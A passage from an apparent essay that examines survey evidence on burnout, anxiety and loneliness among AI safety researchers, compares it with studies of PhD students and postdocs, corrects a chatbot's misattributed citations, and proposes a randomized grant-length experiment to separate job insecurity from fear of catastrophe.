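| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
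| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges. About half (52%) said these challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Even so, Greenberg reported that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez asked how that could be true when so many had thought about leaving. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a great deal without having either disorder.

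The published results don't separate independent researchers from employees, or AI safety from the other causes. They also combine loneliness with isolation, so readers can't tell how many of the 32% lacked colleagues and how many had colleagues but still felt lonely. None of the published percentages covers income, contracts or rejection.

With about 80 answers, a result of 32% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 23% to 43%. A breakdown by type of job would have been even less precise. If 15 of the 80 had been independent researchers and five of them had reported loneliness or isolation, the true rate among independents could have been from about 15% to 58%.

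### People who don't answer, and people who have left

Those ranges account only for chance, not for who chose to take part. People who are struggling may be more interested than others in a survey about psychological challenges, or too exhausted to fill it in.

Greenberg hasn't published a response rate, but another survey shows how much the people who don't respond can matter. *Investigating PhD students' wellbeing and mental health* covers 352 PhD students at the University of Pavia in Italy, 36.3% of those invited. Of the respondents, 18.5% met the criteria for a mood disorder in the previous year. The rate among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6.7%, if none of the other students had a mood disorder, to 70%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible.

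A survey of people in a field also misses anyone who has already left. Suppose 100 people enter AI safety and 30 become seriously distressed. If half of those 30 leave, along with a tenth of the other 70, 15 of the remaining 78 people (19%) are distressed. If distressed people are twice as likely to answer a survey, the measured rate will be 32%. The two errors almost cancel out here, but with slightly different numbers the result could be far too high or far too low.

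The evidence on precarity is especially limited for people who have left the field. Researchers who run out of money and go back to their old jobs, as the developer in Kagoshima did, may have suffered most from insecure funding, and they are the hardest to find.

### Ordinary work stress or the weight of catastrophe?

Greenberg's results started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about causes. One commenter compared them with figures for PhD students and postdocs and found the rates broadly similar. Few academics think about human extinction at work, so the commenter suspected that AI safety had reproduced familiar workplace problems, including long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. The commenter accepted that fear of catastrophe also contributed. But people in the field have a motive to overrate that explanation, because it flatters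 them.

A second person accepted that the rates of distress were similar, or even worse in AI safety, but thought the causes were different. They argued that academics are distressed because they have low pay, too much competition and no job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks these pressures. They thought something else must therefore be distressing AI safety workers, most likely the strain of thinking about catastrophe every day.

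The reply to this was the gig-economy argument described earlier, that early careers in AI safety are insecure in much the same way as postdocs' careers. On this argument, similar rates of distress are weaker evidence for a special burden than the second person thought, though catastrophic risk may still contribute to the distress.

The reply is right that many early-career researchers face these pressures. The claim that AI safety offers more security than early-career academia may well be true for permanent staff. Greenberg's results don't show how many respondents belonged to each group, so we can't safely apply either description to the whole sample.

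Even perfect agreement between the percentages wouldn't reveal the causes. In this invented example, each row shows how many people in every hundred are distressed for a given reason:

| Source of distress | Academia | AI safety, ordinary causes | AI safety, special burden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything unrelated to work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Insecurity and competition | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Fear of catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 15 |
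| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three columns have the same total, so you can't distinguish them with a survey that measures only totals. The people who enter the two fields may also differ from the start. If AI safety attracts people prone to worry, it could have a high rate of anxiety even if the work harmed nobody.

### Correcting the academic figures

The commenter had used a chatbot to find the figures for academics, and it attributed some of them to the wrong studies. It said *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdocs found that 39.3% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder and 26.5% had symptoms of depression. Those numbers come from *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 117 postdocs in Massachusetts between April and July 2022. The chatbot probably confused the two because the paper cites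 the *Nature* survey in its introduction. One figure in the exchange does come from the *Nature* survey, in which 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research because of mental health concerns related to their work.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pools the results of many studies, also gives figures for PhD students: 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety. The depression figure comes from 16 studies with 23,469 students, and the anxiety figure from nine studies with 15,626. The chatbot wrongly gave the anxiety totals for the whole meta-analysis.

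The 24% figure for loneliness comes from *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 222 doctoral researchers in and around Berlin. The survey ran in January and February 2021, during a strict lockdown, when many people who weren't doing a doctorate were lonely too.

The chatbot used an earlier *Nature* survey of PhD students as evidence of trouble switching off. In that survey, 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns, but people can be concerned about it without having trouble switching off. According to Inside Higher Ed, the survey covered about 6,300 students, of whom 36% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their PhD.

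With the sources corrected, the main comparisons look like this:

| Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | What the academic figure measures | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anxiety or worry, 54% | 39% | Postdocs above a screening threshold | Lo and colleagues |
| Anxiety or worry, 54% | 17% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms | Satinsky and colleagues |
| Hopelessness or depression, 29% | 27% | Postdocs above a screening threshold | Lo and colleagues |
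| Hopelessness or depression, 29% | 24% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms | Satinsky and colleagues |
| Loneliness or isolation, 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers with severe loneliness in lockdown | Naumann and colleagues |
| Considered cutting back or leaving, 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving because of mental health | *Nature*'s postdoc survey |

Each of these rows compares figures that were measured differently. Lo and colleagues asked postdocs how often in the past two weeks they had felt nervous or been unable to stop worrying, scored each answer from 0 to 3, and counted a total of 3 or more as a sign of an anxiety disorder. Greenberg's respondents only had to choose "anxiety or worry" from a list.

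A fairer comparison would use the part of Greenberg's survey on disorders, where he found "very few" cases. He didn't give a number and may have used a stricter threshold. But if "very few" means less than 10%, his respondents were doing much better than the Massachusetts postdocs. The rates may therefore differ on the most comparable measure, although both sides of the forum argument assumed they were similar.

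Canada's postdoc association, CAPS, used a list of problems more like Greenberg's. In its *All is not well with Canada’s postdoctoral scholars*, 79% of postdocs reported mental health challenges in 2020. Of those, 38% reported loneliness and 35% anxiety or panic attacks, which would be about 30% and 28% of all postdocs surveyed. The loneliness figure is close to Greenberg's 32%, but the anxiety figure is much lower than his 54%, perhaps because fewer people have panic attacks than worry about work.

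### How the method changes the answer

*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of early-career academics. It covers 138,446 people, fewer than 3% of them postdocs. About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression, two to three times the rate among people of similar age, and about 30% had elevated anxiety, three to five times the rate. The average severity was mild.

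The choice of questionnaire accounted for about a third of the real variation between estimates of how common the problems were. Severity averaged 36 on a scale of 0 to 100 in studies of people who were easy to reach, but about 19 in studies that used a random sample or tried to include everyone. Greenberg's study and the one by Lo and colleagues both relied on volunteers.

Whether Greenberg's 29% looks reassuring or worrying therefore depends on which study it is compared with. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% of participants were above the threshold for moderate to severe depression. In Berlin, 21% were above the threshold on a different questionnaire.

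Satinsky and colleagues wrote that screening questionnaires also identify about twice as many people as clinical interviews do, but still concluded that PhD students had more depression and anxiety than other young adults.

### Before, during and after a PhD

A one-time survey can't show whether a job made people ill or whether people who were already ill were more likely to take it. Two Swedish studies come closer to showing this by using medical records from before and after people started a PhD.

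*PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. These rates are less than a third of those in earlier surveys. After adjusting for the difference in method, they are 43% of the survey rate for depression and 72% for anxiety.

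Keloharju and colleagues also compared the change in students' health after they started a PhD with the change among peers who didn't do one. The change among peers is an estimate of what would probably have happened to the students anyway. For example, if the rate of illness rose from 5% to 8% among students and from 5% to 6% among their peers, the estimated effect of the PhD would be an increase of two percentage points. By this method, all of the students' disadvantage arose during the PhD.

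Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, used prescription records for all of Sweden's PhD students. Before starting, future students took psychiatric medication at about the same rate as similar people with a master's degree. Their use had risen by an estimated 40% by the fifth year, then fell noticeably. PhDs in the data took five years on average, so the fall fits the idea that finishing helps.

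If 50 in every thousand students took medication before the PhD, a 40% increase would mean that 70 did in the fifth year. That is a real harm, but most students would still take none. In the 2024 version of *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, PhD students used more medication than similar people with a master's degree but less than a matched sample of the general population.

Medical records miss people who never seek help. Satinsky and colleagues found that only about a quarter of PhD students with mental health problems reported receiving treatment, so the Swedish rates probably understate how many students are unwell. The change in those rates over time is more informative, unless starting a PhD also makes people more willing to see a doctor.

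The Swedish results are the best evidence that early research careers can damage mental health even when researchers don't fear a catastrophe. They can't show how much of the damage comes from insecurity, because a PhD also involves a difficult project, a powerful supervisor and years of waiting for results. Most Swedish PhD students are salaried employees with several years of funding, so six-month grants can't explain their distress. AI safety researchers who live on six-month grants have less security than these students, but often more freedom.

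### Insecure jobs and loneliness

Job insecurity plausibly causes distress, but the evidence from academia is indirect. Vox's *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety* describes a report by the Young Academy, a Dutch organisation of researchers, which links these symptoms to temporary contracts, pressure to publish and a lack of social safety. Such a link can't show how much better people would feel with a permanent contract.

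Naumann and colleagues found that doctoral researchers who were happier with their career prospects had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, even after accounting for factors such as gender, previous diagnoses and the strength of their social network. Those with a stronger network also had fewer symptoms. People doing an individual doctorate reported more burnout than those in a structured programme, but the type of doctorate didn't predict depression or anxiety. The two types of doctorate roughly parallel independent research and a fellowship, and the results suggest that structure may protect against some problems more than others.

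Dreisoerner and colleagues argue that the main causes are structural, partly because distress differed little by characteristics such as gender and academic discipline, but distress spread evenly across these groups could have many causes. They also compared countries and found no significant difference in distress between systems that depend on grants and those with structured contracts and more career security. Samples from the United States, where many research careers depend on grants, had slightly less distress than others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that insecurity contributes to distress, because each country contains both kinds of job.

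The evidence on loneliness has the same weakness. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety in people who were lonelier, had more imposter thoughts, worked longer weeks or had spent more years in their PhD. But depression makes people withdraw from others, so it could cause loneliness as well as result from it.

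Dreisoerner and colleagues found that samples with more loneliness had very slightly less distress, but only 11 studies had the data, and the effect was too small to matter in practice. Comparing whole samples can also hide patterns within them. Even if the lonelier students at every university are more depressed, the university with the most loneliness could have the least depression because it has the best health service.

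Lo and colleagues report unusually clear effect sizes for two other conditions: control over how to do one's work and control over the boundary between work and private life. On five-point scales, each extra point of control over methods was associated with 0.40 more points of life balance (how well people's lives matched their needs), and each extra point of control over boundaries with 0.50 more. Each extra point of life balance was associated with 69% lower odds of depressive symptoms. Someone who would otherwise have a 27% chance of these symptoms would then have about a 10% chance.

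Independent researchers usually have a lot of control over how they work, which should help them. Many may have less control over the boundary between work and personal life, because nobody tells them to stop for the day and another application is always due. Trouble switching off was also the most common problem in Greenberg's survey. However, Lo and colleagues measured everything at the same time, and depressed people may see the rest of their lives more negatively, so more control might improve mental health by much less than these numbers suggest.

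Poor mental health can also cause precarity. Someone too depressed to finish a paper or write an application may lose their funding. Others may choose independent work because they already find an office too stressful. In Berlin, 16% of the doctoral researchers had received a diagnosis before starting their PhD. About half of them received another one afterwards, while 13% of the rest received their first.

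### Fear, meaning and freedom

Believing that AI may cause a catastrophe can affect both an AI safety researcher's career and their mood. It might lead someone to leave a permanent job for a six-month grant and also keep them awake at night. A survey would then find more anxiety among people on short grants even if the grants had not caused any of it.

Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described patients in a constant state of low-level emergency who felt unable to slow down. Some were lonely because friends and relatives thought they were alarmist or had joined a cult. Others found it hard to relate to some of their closest friends because they disagreed about, for example, whether it is acceptable to work at a leading AI company. A permanent job wouldn't solve any of these problems. Therapists see people who have sought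 help, so their patients may be more troubled than most.

The most common problems in Greenberg's survey fit both explanations. A researcher might keep working at midnight because AI seems dangerous or because their grant ends in March. One respondent wrote that when the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough", which does sound specific to trying to prevent disasters. Greenberg also thinks people compete to be seen as the hardest worker, which could happen in any ambitious profession. Only 22% chose fear of death, and about 9% mentioned it in open-ended answers. Fear of catastrophe can take other forms, but these numbers aren't evidence that thoughts of death dominate most respondents' working lives.

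Several respondents said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying that work had improved their mental health. Early-career academics also generally report high job satisfaction despite high rates of distress, according to Dreisoerner and colleagues. Someone can find their work meaningful and enjoy the freedom to choose it, yet still be badly affected by not knowing whether they can continue.

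If working on AI safety relieves fear, losing a position could be worse for a frightened researcher than for someone who sees it as an ordinary job. They would lose their income and their way of coping with the fear at the same time. In that case, insecurity and fear would strengthen each other. Suppose these are the rates of serious distress in four groups:

| | Secure job | Insecure job |
|---|---:|---:|
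| Little fear of catastrophe | 10% | 18% |
| Strong fear of catastrophe | 15% | 30% |

For frightened people in insecure jobs, a secure job would lower the rate of distress by 15 percentage points, and losing their fear would lower it by 12. Those add up to 27 points, although the group's rate is only 20 points above that of people with neither problem. There would then be no single answer to the forum argument over which cause explains more of the distress. Asking how much each change would help would be more useful, especially since a funder can lengthen a grant but can't easily make someone less afraid.

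### A study that could separate the causes

A good study would start with all applicants to several fellowships and funds in one year, including those who are rejected, and contact them every three months for at least two years, even if they leave the field. It would also include the other groups needed to fill in the table above, such as permanent AI safety staff who worry about catastrophe and machine-learning postdocs on short contracts who don't.

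Participants would complete standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness, so that researchers could compare the results with those from academia. They would also report how many months of funding they have left, how many hours they spend with colleagues, who gives them informed feedback, how many of their applications have failed and how much they worry about AI. Researchers could then see whether the same person becomes more anxious as their remaining funding falls from ten months to two. They could have learned from the collapse of FTX how sudden insecurity affects people in the field if anyone had been collecting such data beforehand.

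An experiment would be even better. MATS extensions already last from 6 to 12 months, so the programme could choose half of its extension fellows at random and promise them 12 months from the start. The others would get six months at the same monthly pay, with the chance to renew. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between a person's scores before and after. The other numbers give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With *d* = 0.3, a fairly small effect, and *r* = 0.6, each group needs about 112 people. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, so three cohorts of that size would be enough if three quarters of fellows took an extension.

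If insecurity contributes to distress, the two groups should feel similar at first, then diverge around the fourth month, when fellows with six months of funding have to start looking for more. A similar experiment could test the effect of isolation by giving a random half of independent researchers a weekly call with someone who understands their work. Nobody can assign fear of catastrophe at random, but researchers could check whether longer grants help the most frightened people more than others. They could also compare grantees with permanent staff who are equally worried about AI. If the permanent staff were just as distressed, longer grants would probably do little for researchers' mental health.
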